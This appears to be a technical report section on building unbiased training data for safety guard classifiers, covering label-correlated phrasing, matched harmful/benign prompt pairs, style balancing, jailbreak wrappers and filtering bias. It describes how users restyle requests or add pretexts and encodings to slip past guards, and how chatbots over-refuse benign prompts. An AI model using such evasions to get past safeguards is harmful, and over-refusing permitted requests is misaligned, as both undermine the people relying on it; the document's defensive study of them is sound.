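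In WildJailbreak's direct prompts, "how can I" occurs 7,466 times in the benign class and at most 415 times in the harmful class, according to the phrase list described earlier. The total count n is therefore at most 7,881, and the benign share p is at least 0.947. If the harmful count is 415, the standard error under an even split is √(0.25/7,881), or 0.0056, which puts p about 79 standard errors above 0.5 (z ≈ 79). If the harmful count is lower, z is higher.

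Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold because a test of thousands of words will flag some by chance. They divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, which gives a z threshold of about 5.

The calculation treats each occurrence as a separate prompt, as Gardner and colleagues do. If every prompt with "how can I" contained it twice, the true n would be half as large and z would be about 56. Prompts that one generator produces from the same few examples also aren't independent, so z is more useful for ranking phrases than for calculating a literal probability. Neither problem is large enough to explain the association between "how can I" and the label.

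The bigger problem is that z grows with the size of the dataset. At a threshold of 5, a phrase that occurs 100 times has to fall in one class 75% of the time to count as significant. With 10,000 occurrences, 52.5% is enough, and with a million, 50.25%. Gardner and colleagues prove that any bias in how people write examples, however slight, will exceed the threshold in a large enough dataset. In SNLI, the words most strongly tied to the neutral label by this measure are "for" and "to".

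A developer should therefore report the size of each effect next to its z. One simple measure is the accuracy of a rule that uses only that phrase:

| Phrase in WildJailbreak | Share in the class it favours (p) | Expected share (p0) | z | Accuracy of a rule using only this phrase | Majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how can I (direct) | 0.95 benign | 0.50 | 79 | 57.0% | 50.0% |
| on how to (direct) | 0.74 harmful | 0.50 | 32 | 52.1% | 50.0% |
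| I want you (adversarial) | 0.73 harmful | 0.51 | 48 | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| you are a (adversarial) | 0.53 benign | 0.49 | 14 | 52.4% | 51.2% |

"You are a" scores almost three times the threshold, but a prompt that contains it is only slightly more likely than average to be benign. A developer with limited time would do better to start with "how can I".

Weak cues can still affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave models trained on inference data a single word as input. For SNLI, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest z for that label than on the 50 with the lowest. For a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ, but a model can combine many weak cues in the same prompt.

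The test covers only phrases that someone thought to count. *UNMASK* (2026) widens the search with a language model, which reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't required by the task. The model writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A developer could run this code on both classes and calculate z for each pattern.

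### What happened when models wrote inference data

The closest controlled evidence comes from a 2024 study of natural language inference, not safety. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. For each premise, the models wrote one hypothesis per label. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. With three labels, guessing would be right about a third of the time.

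A fine-tuned classifier chose the correct label for 72% of the crowd workers' hypotheses, but 86% of Mistral's, 91% of Llama's and 96% of GPT-4's. The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, a slightly higher rate than for SNLI, so bad labels don't explain the gap.

Some of the clues were in the phrasing. In Mistral's data, 99% of the 16,707 occurrences of "There" were in hypotheses that followed from the premise, and the word also appears in the instructions. Other clues were in the content, such as GPT-4's use of "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, because it contradicts almost any photo caption that isn't about swimming. A generator of harmful prompts could similarly overuse one crime, and a style-only audit would miss that.

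The clues were much less useful on human writing. When tested on crowd workers' hypotheses, the score of the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses fell from 96% to 65%, and the score of the one trained on Mistral's fell from 86% to 51%.

In a follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the researchers cut the classifier's vocabulary to the ten most informative words. The classifier still exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, but barely beat the majority-class rate on SNLI. They caution that they used a single prompt and that the harm to models trained on such data is unclear. All three generators date from 2023, so a current model might do better or worse.

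Later work suggests that developers can break at least the simplest links between wording and label. In SNLI, "nobody is" always signalled a contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a model-written test set in which the same phrase appears equally often under the opposite label.

### When harmful users do write differently

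A style difference in a dataset may also exist in the world. People who want something harmful may send more commands or longer cover stories. If so, a developer who balances those traits discards evidence. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their audit, since TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions and a true answer often does need a negation.

To check whether the difference exists in real traffic, the developer has people label a sample of logged requests, then runs the style-only classifier from the audit on them without retraining it. A score near chance means that the link between style and label came from the generator, while a good score means that at least part of it is real. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from requests that an existing filter flagged, because a filter that reacts to blunt wording would fill the harmful class with blunt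 requests. It also has to be large. If 1% of requests are harmful, labelling 10,000 yields about 100 harmful ones, and if 60 of those are commands, the true share of commands among harmful requests could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

A real difference may still be much smaller in the logs than in the dataset. Suppose that 60% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones in the logs are commands, and the rest are questions. A command should then multiply the odds of harm by 1.5. If the corresponding rates in the dataset are 90% and 10%, a classifier learns to multiply the odds by 9 for a command and divide them by 9 for a question. An attacker who turns a command into a question therefore lowers the classifier's odds of harm by a factor of 81. With the rates in the logs, the same change would lower them by a factor of 2.25.

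Namjoo and colleagues measured what happens when the style cues reverse. They took the classifier that used only the six surface features of TruthfulQA's answers and tested it on 131 new pairs of true and false statements. They had told a language model to write these naturally, without favoring or avoiding negation, hedging or length. The classifier picked the true statement 59.5% of the time, so the cues may have had some value. They then had a model write another 131 pairs in which the false statements had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the classifier got every pair wrong. That result was nearly guaranteed, since the second set targeted those six features, but richer classifiers also did worse. One that used the internal representations of a Llama model fell from 63% on the first set to 27% on the second.

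Chatbot users already change their style to get past safeguards. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found that changes of style, syntax, format and genre are among the most common jailbreak tactics in chat logs from users who had not been instructed to attack the chatbot. Many other people send harmful requests without disguising them. A style cue would help catch some of these requests, but they are also the ones a guard can most easily recognize from their content.

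A difference between the classes is worth keeping if it appears in labelled traffic and users would have to give something up to change it. Someone who wants a working method for making a poison has to ask for usable detail, so a request for exact quantities partly reflects intent. The dataset can therefore contain more such requests in the harmful class, at roughly the rate found in the logs. Users can change a greeting, a question mark or an opening word without giving anything up, so the classes should match on those even if the logs show a difference. Without labelled traffic, matching is also safer for most other traits, because ignoring a real 60-to-40 difference loses the guard a little evidence, while relying on an invented 90-to-10 difference can leave it no more accurate than chance.

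## Generating harmful and benign prompts as matched pairs

Matching the two classes one trait at a time is slow, and a developer can only match the traits that someone has noticed. The alternative is to write the prompts as matched pairs, in which a harmful and a benign prompt share their topic, vocabulary and style but differ in intent. In this invented pair, the first prompt asks for help with a mild kind of fraud:

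- "How can I return a dress I've worn once and convince the shop it's new?"
- "How can I return a dress I've never worn and convince the shop it's new?"

Both prompts are 15-word questions that open with "How can I", so a classifier can only tell them apart by what has happened to the dress.

### Small edits that flip the label

The method comes from research on sentiment and inference. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers revise labelled texts, such as film reviews, making only the changes needed for a different label to be correct. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each kind as those trained on that kind alone, and they relied less on incidental details such as a film's genre.

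Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to test data in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They edited existing test examples slightly, usually changing the correct label, and called each group of variants a contrast set. They did this for ten datasets, and models scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

The reason the method works is simple. Let F be everything that the two members of a pair have in common, and Y the label. Every value of F occurs equally often under each label, so

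P(F | harmful) = P(F | benign), and therefore I(F;Y) = 0.

If both prompts in a pair share a feature F, a classifier that used only F would give them the same label and be right exactly half the time. The same holds for combinations of shared features, so the developer avoids the endless balancing that Schwartz and Stanovsky warned about.

Matching guarantees only that the words a pair shares can't predict the label. Anything that does predict it must be in the words that differ, and if those differ in the same way across thousands of pairs, they become a new shortcut. For example, if every benign prompt about returns contained "never", a classifier could learn that word and ignore the rest.

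### How HaloGuard 1.0 builds its pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* starts from a written policy that divides harmful behaviour into narrow subcategories. They have to be narrow because a category as broad as "violence" has no obvious benign counterpart. Each subcategory has a list of cue words that it shares with innocent uses, such as the arson terms quoted earlier, and a second list of the innocent uses that are easiest to confuse with it. For choosing an accelerant, these uses are analysing fire investigation reports, detecting accelerants in forensic work, lighting campfires and teaching fire science.

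The next step is to write one benign counterpart for every harmful subcategory. Each counterpart is a specification for prompts. It names a topic and four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, and it takes the viewpoint of a defender or a scholar. It also uses one of nine legitimate angles:

- legal
- historical
- scientific
- statistical
- journalistic
- policy
- clinical or forensic
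- detection or enforcement
- etymological

Each specification ends with a ban on operational detail. If a counterpart is missing, the build fails. A check against search results confirmed that the references were real and corrected errors, which occurred at a rate of about 3% during development.

A language model then writes the harmful prompt and its benign counterpart in a single call, with both imitating the style of a real prompt. The two share their register and surface vocabulary, and an identifier links them. A single call should keep them more closely matched than separate batches, like those for WildJailbreak's direct prompts, because the model has the first prompt in its context when it writes the second. The generator's instructions also rule out harmful requests disguised as fiction, history or past events, which might otherwise be labeled benign. Later, a filter rejects or rewrites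 benign prompts that have become usable instructions for harm.

Subcategories are matched one to one, but individual prompts apparently are not. The source pool has 155,769 benign twins. If each had its own harmful partner and both carried the identifier, at least 311,538 records would have an identifier, but only 231,231 do. Some benign twins must therefore share a harmful partner or lack an identifier. The finished dataset also has more benign prompts close to a harmful topic (602,769) than harmful prompts (440,545), so a cue word could occur more often in benign prompts and become weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

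HaloGuard's developers compared their guard with others on public benchmarks, but they don't report training a version without the matched pairs. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark scores how much the pairs contributed to its performance.

### Keeping each family of prompts in one split

Pairing creates groups of closely related prompts, so developers need to take care when dividing the data for training and testing. HaloGuard's developers treat a base prompt, its benign twin and every reworded, encoded or translated version of either as one family. They put each family entirely in the training, evaluation or test set.

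About 97% of HaloGuard's records are in the training set, so if the developers had assigned records at random, about 97% of paired test prompts would have had their partners there. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that the test would then measure recognition of a familiar topic and vocabulary.

For relatives with the same label, such as translations, this is the near-duplicate problem described earlier. The argument is weaker for the partner in a pair, which has the opposite label, so a guard that recognized only the topic would tend to misclassify it. In both cases, though, the test would no longer show how the guard handles an unfamiliar request.

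String matching would miss many of these related prompts, because a translated or encoded version can share almost no characters with the original. The developer therefore has to record each prompt's family when generating it.

### Having many models write both sides

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes guard models for AI agents, which can run commands and use tools. Its developers generated matched pairs with 74 open models, and each model wrote both the risky and the benign member of its pairs. A model's habitual phrasings should therefore appear under both labels. In Ilin and colleagues' dataset, by contrast, uncensored models wrote one class and censored models wrote the other.

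The developers gave each model definitions of 160 kinds of risky request, which made up to 11,840 combinations of model and risk. In a second round, they used risky prompts from the first as examples for generating more pairs. They then kept about 1,000 prompts per risk, balanced across the models.

The instructions still describe the two sides of each pair differently. Risky prompts should imitate "the behavioral patterns and linguistic habits of real attackers", while benign prompts should resemble reasonable requests from normal users. The benign prompts must also closely resemble the risky ones on the surface, so the generator has to reconcile the two requirements. If it writes attackers as blunt and normal users as polite, its pairs will differ in tone as well as intent.

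The output format could add to the difference. After planning the pairs, the generator lists all the risky prompts and then all the benign ones, in matching order. Each benign prompt usually follows another benign prompt, so each list could develop its own sentence pattern. Writing each pair on adjacent lines would take no extra effort and might prevent this, though the developers didn't compare the two formats.

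The example pairs in *SingGuard-NSFA* vary in how well they control style. In the 12 pairs about generating malicious code, every risky prompt begins with "Write" and every benign one with "How to". The prompts in each pair share a topic and some technical terms, but the first word alone distinguishes them. By contrast, one pair about false urgency changes little except the request. Both prompts begin "Emergency! The server is under attack!", but one is a demand for users' encryption keys and the other is a request to check resource use.

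The difference may come from how the policy defines each risk. False urgency is a matter of how a request is phrased, so a close benign counterpart has to keep the urgent tone. Malicious code is defined by its content, so the writer can change the sentence form in the benign version without noticing. The examples illustrate the policy and aren't a sample of the training data, but if the generators were given examples like these, they probably copied the pattern.

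Filtering can also separate the members of a pair. SingGuard filters the risky and benign prompts independently, so it can remove one and keep the other. Its malicious-code classifier was trained on 147,935 risky prompts but only 46,562 benign ones from the paired generation for that risk. Some risky prompts count under several risks, so these figures don't give the exact share of broken pairs, but many risky prompts evidently had no benign partner left. Discarding both members whenever one fails would keep the balance but shrink the dataset.

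### When legitimate framing gives the label away

HaloGuard's nine angles give benign prompts a realistic purpose, which a minimal edit may not. But they also add a second difference between the two prompts in a pair. With the detection angle, the benign partner of the fraudulent dress question might be "How do shops detect returned dresses that customers have worn?" The topic is the same, but the writer now wants information about the fraud instead of help committing it, and the question no longer uses "I". A classifier could pass any prompt that mentions laws, statistics or detection, regardless of what the writer wants.

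Using nine angles instead of one makes the benign class more diverse but doesn't remove the confound. If all nine appear only in benign prompts, any of them still reveals the label. A guard that relied on them would wrongly block the shopper who has never worn the dress, because her question has no scholarly or protective framing. It would also let the other shopper through if he claimed to be writing about the history of retail fraud.

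Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *The Safety Operator*, a study of how safety instructions affect chatbots. They needed more than the 100 pairs in JailbreakBench, an existing benchmark, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 more. They banned phrases such as "how to defend against" and "security measures to protect" from the harmless prompts, reasoning that models "trivially identify" prompts containing them as safe and almost never refuse them. A test full of such prompts would make any chatbot appear not to over-refuse.

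Dherin and colleagues mention this as a design decision without reporting an experiment on it, and they studied chatbots, not guards. Still, their observation suggests that protective wording can be a strong sign of safety to a model. A developer who generates benign prompts without banning such wording is likely to get many prompts that contain it. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, the benign prompts in all 12 example pairs about cyberattack guidance concern protection, detection or auditing.

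The ban replaced one common framing with another. Dherin and colleagues asked for about 150 of the 200 harmless prompts to be educational or analytical, at least 22 to be creative, and at most four to be practical or protective. They set no such quotas for the harmful prompts. Their published instructions, which they condensed slightly, include rules about length and directness only for the harmful prompts. These differences may matter little in a test of over-refusal, but in training data they would give a guard model several ways to identify the benign class.

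Neither *HaloGuard 1.0* nor *SingGuard-NSFA* reports whether framing predicts the label in its pairs. HaloGuard's design gives some reason for concern because it requires the nine angles only for benign prompts. If the generator drops harmful requests disguised with historical framing instead of labeling them harmful, that framing will become even more strongly associated with the benign label.

The only policy it prints in full, on violence, has a related difference between a harmful entry and a benign one. The entry for choosing accelerants calls for direct requests, role-play and hypothetical questions, at three levels of detail that include step-by-step instructions. The benign entry, for business idioms such as "crush the competition", calls only for direct requests at the level of an overview. Across the whole dataset, such differences could associate role-play and detail with harm,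 even though these two entries aren't a matched pair.

Other parts of the design counter the confound. HaloGuard's developers apply wrappers to both harmful and benign prompts, and some of these wrappers give the request an educational or research pretext. The dataset also has 216,137 everyday benign prompts that aren't the counterpart of any harmful subcategory. Whether this is enough depends on how often each framing occurs in each class, which *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report.

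A developer can measure the confound by running the style-only classifiers described earlier on the pairs alone. The classifiers' accuracy should be close to 50%. Splitting by family won't reveal the problem, because the same nine angles appear in every split. A better test is to leave one angle out of training, then check how often the guard wrongly flags benign prompts with that angle and benign prompts with no angle.

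The most direct remedy is to vary intent and framing separately, so that each topic produces four prompts instead of two:

| | Plain personal request | Legal or educational framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | How can I return a dress I've worn once and convince the shop it's new? | For my course on consumer law, how can I convince a shop that the dress I wore on Saturday is new? |
| **Benign** | How can I return a dress I've never worn and convince the shop it's new? | For my course on consumer law, how do courts treat people who return worn dresses as new? |

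If all four cells are the same size, neither the personal request nor the mention of a course predicts the label. The bottom-right prompt still asks about courts while its harmful neighbour asks for a method, but that difference is part of what makes it benign. Of the four prompts, a generator is least likely to write the harmful one with a legitimate framing unless the developer asks for it.

### Whether paired data makes a better classifier

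Outside safety, the results are mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared natural language inference models trained on revised pairs with models trained on a similar number of ordinary examples. The models trained on pairs generalized no better and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples.

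Joshi and He (2022) give two reasons why counterfactual edits can be ineffective in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. People tend to edit only some of the features that matter, so a model may not learn the others. The edits can also strengthen an existing spurious correlation if people keep making the same kind of change.

Both problems could affect safety data. "Convince the shop" appears on both sides of the dress pair, so a classifier learns to ignore it, although it may be partial evidence of dishonesty in real traffic. HaloGuard's repeated angles are an example of the second problem. Pairing also reduces topic coverage, since 1,000 paired prompts cover at most 500 topics. That matters less when a language model can easily write more pairs.

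The most direct evidence from safety training comes from *Safety for Whom?* by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-8B, an open chatbot model, to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion but answer other political questions. Their generator rewrote each harmful prompt twice, once as a harmful paraphrase and once as a benign counterpart. This avoids a dataset in which only the benign prompts are rewrites.

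The researchers tested the chatbot on 1,539 held-out pairs. When its training data didn't include the benign counterparts, it refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts but also 32.94% of the benign ones. After they added about 5,000 benign counterparts, it refused 87.72% of the harmful prompts and 4.16% of the benign ones. Its average accuracy on harmful and benign prompts rose from about 79% to 92%.

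Refusals fell by 29 percentage points on the benign prompts and by 4 on the harmful ones. If the chatbot had merely learned to answer anything in the pair generator's style, refusals would have fallen by similar amounts on both, so it had learned something that distinguishes the two. That could be intent or a framing that the generator gives to benign prompts, which would also appear in the test pairs because the same generator wrote them. López-Ávila and colleagues also hadn't finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test data. And the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of adding benign political prompts of any kind.

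SingGuard's developers did test their guards on prompts from other sources. The largest model had a precision of 95.3% on their own benchmark of user requests and 85.8% on requests from five public benchmarks, while its recall barely changed. Given the number of prompts in each class, these figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of benign prompts on the developers' benchmark and about 33% on the public ones.

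A guard that had learned how its generators phrase benign prompts would show this pattern, but the result neither confirms nor rules out such a shortcut. WildGuard, which wasn't trained on SingGuard's data, went from about 1% to 39% by the same calculation, so much of the change probably comes from the second test. That test's benign labels are also doubtful, because the researchers had selected the original requests for seeming risky, and seven models later voted on the final labels.

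### Unreliable labels in close pairs

Making two prompts more alike matches their styles better but makes their labels less certain. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues discarded the hard negatives they had generated for chemical weapons. The JailbreakBench pairs have a similar problem. One pair matches a harmless request for a program that encrypts a user's file system with a harmful request for ransomware. Dherin and colleagues point out that only intent separates such prompts and that answering the harmless one could also provide a harmful capability. The harmless prompt doesn't state its intent, so a guard trained on the pair would learn from a label that the text doesn't support.

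Sometimes the label depends on where the policy sets the threshold for harm. *SingGuard-NSFA* lists a request to calculate 2+3 with step-by-step reasoning as benign, but lists the same request with "exhaustive" step-by-step reasoning and verification as resource abuse, which means trying to waste computing power. The two prompts are almost identical in style, but many people would call both harmless.

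SingGuard tells its generators not to write a pair if the boundary is unclear. It then discards any prompt whose label a second model disputes, and uses a third model to check the rest. This should remove many errors, but it could also bring back the framing confound. A model can easily classify "How do shops detect returned dresses that customers have worn?" as benign. It may be less confident about a question from a shopper who wants to convince the shop that her dress is new, even though she is telling the truth. If the filter discards her question and keeps the one about detection, protective framing will be more common among the remaining benign prompts than it was in the generator's output.

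Reviewers can check a sample of the labels, but they should see each prompt without its partner. A reviewer who sees both knows that one is supposed to be harmful and can pick the worse one. A guard model has to classify each prompt alone, so if reviewers can't agree on a label under the same conditions, the developer should rewrite the pair or leave it out.

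## Giving both classes the same range of styles

Matched pairs equalise style only between prompts that have a partner, and most datasets also contain prompts without one. A developer can instead equalise style across the whole dataset by choosing each prompt's style without regard to its label. If both labels get the same styles at the same rates, a prompt's style doesn't help predict its label.

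The two classes are matched only in the styles that the developer requests. The generator may follow the request more closely for one class, or a filter may later remove more of one style from one class, so the developer also has to count the styles in the final data.

### Stating the style in the prompt

The simplest way to request a style is to name it in the generator's prompt. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues introduced this method as AttrPrompt in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), which dealt with topic classification, not safety. In their ordinary prompt, they asked ChatGPT for a news article on a given topic. In the AttrPrompt version, they also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and location, with new random values for each request.

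Some attributes are class-independent, meaning that every class uses the same values. Length, for example, can be 30 to 80 words or 100 to 150 words in any class. Other attributes, such as subtopic, are class-dependent, because articles about tennis and the federal budget need different subtopics. In a safety dataset, length, tone, sentence form and format should all be class-independent.

| Test data | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, AttrPrompt | Accuracy, real training data | Cost per 1,000 examples, ordinary and AttrPrompt |
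|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | $0.76, $1.05 |
| Product reviews | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% | $0.77, $0.87 |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% | $0.65, $0.84 |
| StackExchange questions | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% | $0.69, $0.90 |

The longer prompts made each example 13% to 38% more expensive, but AttrPrompt matched or beat ordinary prompts with only 5% of their budget. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute and varied the rest, accuracy usually fell. They also combined the best single value of each attribute into one fixed setting, which did significantly worse than random values, so using many styles works better than finding one good style.

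AttrPrompt varied subject matter and style together, so these gains could have come from either. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*. Their task was intent classification, in this case working out what a customer wants when they message a chatbot. Their style attributes described how people type to chatbots, for example in formal questions, commands, a few keywords or slang.

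On real trip-planning conversations, a Llama-based classifier was 66.0% accurate when its training data had no attributes. Topic attributes raised this to 71.5%, style attributes to 75.1%, and both together to 72.2%. A smaller classifier was 63.4% accurate without attributes, 59.5% with topic attributes, and 66.2% with style attributes. On a public dataset, both classifiers also did best with style attributes alone.

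Another experiment by Abbasiantaeb and colleagues resembles a safety dataset with real benign prompts and synthetic harmful ones. They trained a classifier on synthetic text for every class, then replaced the text for all but two classes with human writing. The average F1 on the two classes that were still synthetic fell from 0.84 to 0.38. They conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise those classes by the generator's style. The human messages may have differed in content too, so style may not explain the whole drop.

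They also tried adding style afterwards. They had a language model reword real messages in its own style, then trained a second model to turn the rewordings back into the originals, so that it could make synthetic messages sound more human. Stating the style in the original prompt worked better in three of four comparisons, and one version of the second model changed the customer's intent in 7.41% of cases. In a safety dataset, an error like that could turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one that is still labeled harmful.

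Generators don't always follow a requested length. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a stricter control for synthetic reviews, pairing a length range in the instruction with a matching cap on the output. But a cap can cut a text off mid-sentence. If harmful prompts tend to run longer, more of them will end abruptly, and a classifier could learn to associate abrupt endings with harm. The project also stores the requested attributes with each review, so a developer can compare them with what the generator wrote.

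### Imitating real prompts

A list of attributes can only include styles that somebody thought of. The alternative is to give the generator an anchor prompt, a real prompt whose length, tone and wording it has to imitate. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (2025) describes a method between the two, in which a model summarises the length and language habits of real examples and then generates from the summary. The summary probably loses the oddities of individual writers, which an anchor keeps.

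HaloGuard's developers keep several keyword-searchable pools of anchors. They sample evenly across the sources first and cap each source's weight, so that a large collection doesn't dominate the dataset's style. They also remove placeholders, low-quality text and role-play jailbreaks from the pools. Both members of a matched pair then imitate the same anchor.

It is essential to choose each anchor first and use it for both harmful and benign prompts. Suppose a developer instead took anchors for harmful prompts from logged attacks and anchors for benign prompts from ordinary chats. If 80% of the attacks and 30% of the chats were commands, a generator that imitated them well would reproduce that difference. The prompts would look realistic, but the classifier could still learn to treat commands as harmful.

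WildGuard's data, with 49,550 prompts, is the largest source of anchors and hard negatives listed in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Questions in that data are linked to the safe label, but using each anchor for both members of a pair should cancel the link. However, GPT-4 wrote many of WildGuard's prompts, so some of these "real" anchors are synthetic. Other sources have a role in only one class, such as the 8,066 adversarial prompts for the harmful class and the 5,603 prompts from real users used as examples close to the boundary. If prompts like these enter the dataset directly, or serve as anchors for only one class, their style will again be linked to the label.

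*GRAID* describes a pipeline that rewrites labelled examples, called anchors, one class at a time. The rewrites keep the anchors' labels, so they can inherit any difference between the original classes. Its developers sampled the anchors evenly from 50 length bins, but the rewriting changed the lengths. The average sentence grew from 14.5 words to 25.9 for anchors from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and from 21.4 to 34.2 for those from WildGuard. Rewrites that failed the pipeline's quality checks had shorter sentences, averaging 17.9 and 27.9 words respectively, so the checks favoured long sentences. If a developer expanded only the harmful class this way, long sentences would become associated with the harmful label.

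Prompts generated from an anchor may also lack some features of real prompts. In the experiments for *Fence*, the instructions for spotting synthetic queries came to list a lack of domain-specific technical detail as a sign. A generated banking question can match the length and tone of a real one without reflecting what the bank's customers ask about.

### Correcting for length and polish

HaloGuard's developers assign each prompt to a length band. The generator's output tends to be about one band longer than requested, so they shift their requests towards shorter bands. If the bands were short, medium and long, for example, a developer who wanted medium prompts would mostly request short ones. This method can't produce short prompts, because there is no lower band to request, so the developers add separate limits to keep short, fragmentary prompts in the data.

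The length correction should be calibrated separately for each class. A harmful request may include a cover story or a list of requirements, which could make it overshoot the target length by more than a benign one. Subtracting one band from both classes would then leave the harmful prompts longer. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report lengths by class, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

A second rewrite makes a fraction of the prompts sound more like a person's writing, so that the classifier trains on the same intent in both polished and untidy prose. The report doesn't give the fraction for each class or the rate at which the rewrite changed a prompt's meaning. A developer who copies this step should rewrite the same share of both classes and check the labels again, because Abbasiantaeb and colleagues measured that rate at 7.41% for their own rewriter.

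### Crossing style with label

Crossing two factors means generating every combination of their values, as with intent and framing in the four dress prompts. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) studied monitors, which are classifiers that flag harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI systems. They crossed the label with personas, which are short descriptions of who is writing.

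A language model first wrote ten one-sentence personas, each of which could plausibly belong to someone making a request that a monitor should block or one it should allow. It then wrote 100 scenarios for the first kind of request and, in response to a separate prompt, 100 for the second. For each combination of persona, scenario and label, the model wrote up to 15 dialogues. Since each persona appears with both labels, identifying the writer as a student or an office manager does not help a classifier predict the label.

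The separate lists of attack and harmless scenarios could still differ in topic and phrasing. The stated maximum of 60,000 dialogues (10 personas × 200 scenarios × 2 labels × 15) implies that the model had to write both an allowed and a blocked version of every scenario. If it did, the label could not be predicted from the scenario alone. But a model given an attack scenario and told to write something harmless may well ignore one of the two.

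Martin and Roger used the same instruction for both labels, including its request for typos and unclear wording, and changed only the persona, the scenario and the label. This is good practice, but the instruction also contained the policy, which lists "explain how X works" as a sign of a request to allow and "how do I hack..." as a sign of one to block. The generator could easily have opened prompts in each class with the matching phrase. Using every persona with both labels doesn't remove differences in phrasing that come from the policy.

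In the study, training a model on the cybercrime dialogues improved its detection of dangerous actions in transcripts of AI agents by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. A rule about how the generator phrases users' requests would be unlikely to help on agent transcripts, so the model had probably learned something more general. The study didn't compare crossed data with uncrossed data, so we can't tell whether the crossing was responsible.

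HaloGuard's developers combine jailbreak patterns with encodings and framings in a grid, and they can generate more prompts for any combination that has too few. But the grid differs between the two classes. Benign entries in sensitive areas may cover fewer forms of request than the most serious harmful entries, so the mismatch in the violence policy results from the grid's design.

### Counting what the filter leaves

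Filtering can unbalance even a perfectly crossed dataset. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 prompts for each combination of label and sentence form, then runs the same quality filter on all of them. The filter removes 10% of the prompts in three of the four groups but 60% of the harmful questions, because the judging model tends to rate questions as too mild to count as harmful.

| Stage | Harmful commands | Harmful questions | Benign commands | Benign questions |
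|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After filtering | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| If the developer then trims the benign class at random | 900 | 400 | 650 | 650 |
| If the developer replaces the lost harmful questions | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

After filtering, half of the commands but only 31% of the questions are harmful. The developer may notice that the harmful class is smaller and trim the benign class to match. Both classes now have 1,300 prompts, but labeling every command harmful and every question benign is still correct for 1,550 of the 2,600, or 60%.

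Replacing the lost harmful questions brings the rule back to 50%. At the filter's pass rate of 40%, the developer would have to generate about 1,250 more to get the missing 500. Cutting all four groups to 400 would require no new questions but would discard nearly half of the remaining data. Neither method fully restores the original mix. The harmful questions that pass the filter are probably the bluntest, so the groups would still differ in tone even with equal counts. The developer should therefore either correct the filter or have people review some of the questions it rejected.

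In Martin and Roger's study, filtering cut 53,333 dialogues to 46,623, a loss of about 13%. They don't report the losses by label or persona, so filtering may have undone some of the balance that crossing created. One small table would be enough to report those counts. With more factors, the groups soon become too small to compare one by one. Five lengths, four tones, three sentence forms and two labels make 120 groups, and 10,000 prompts would leave about 83 in each. Checking the factors in pairs is more practical, though it can miss a link that involves three at once.

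### Putting every wrapper on both classes

A wrapper is easy to equalise, because the developer can add it to a finished prompt. HaloGuard's developers apply wrappers to both the harmful and the benign member of a pair, so that neither a role-play scene nor a block of code indicates the label. They use two kinds:

- A language model rewrites the request with one of more than 60 jailbreak patterns, such as a claim of authority or a research pretext. The source data contains 74,419 records with at least one of these.
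- A program changes the surface of the text, for example by encoding it in Base64, putting it in a table or swapping letters for lookalikes. There are 210,396 of these records, and 25,558 records have both kinds of change.

Style changes made by a program are safer than those written by a language model, because the program changes every prompt in exactly the same way. A language model may write a sinister role-play scene for a harmful request and a cheerful one for a benign request, and the scene would then reveal the label. Each style also has to appear at the same rate in both classes, since a role-play scene that is much more common in harmful prompts is still a clue to the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't break its counts down by label, so readers can't use them to check whether the rates match.

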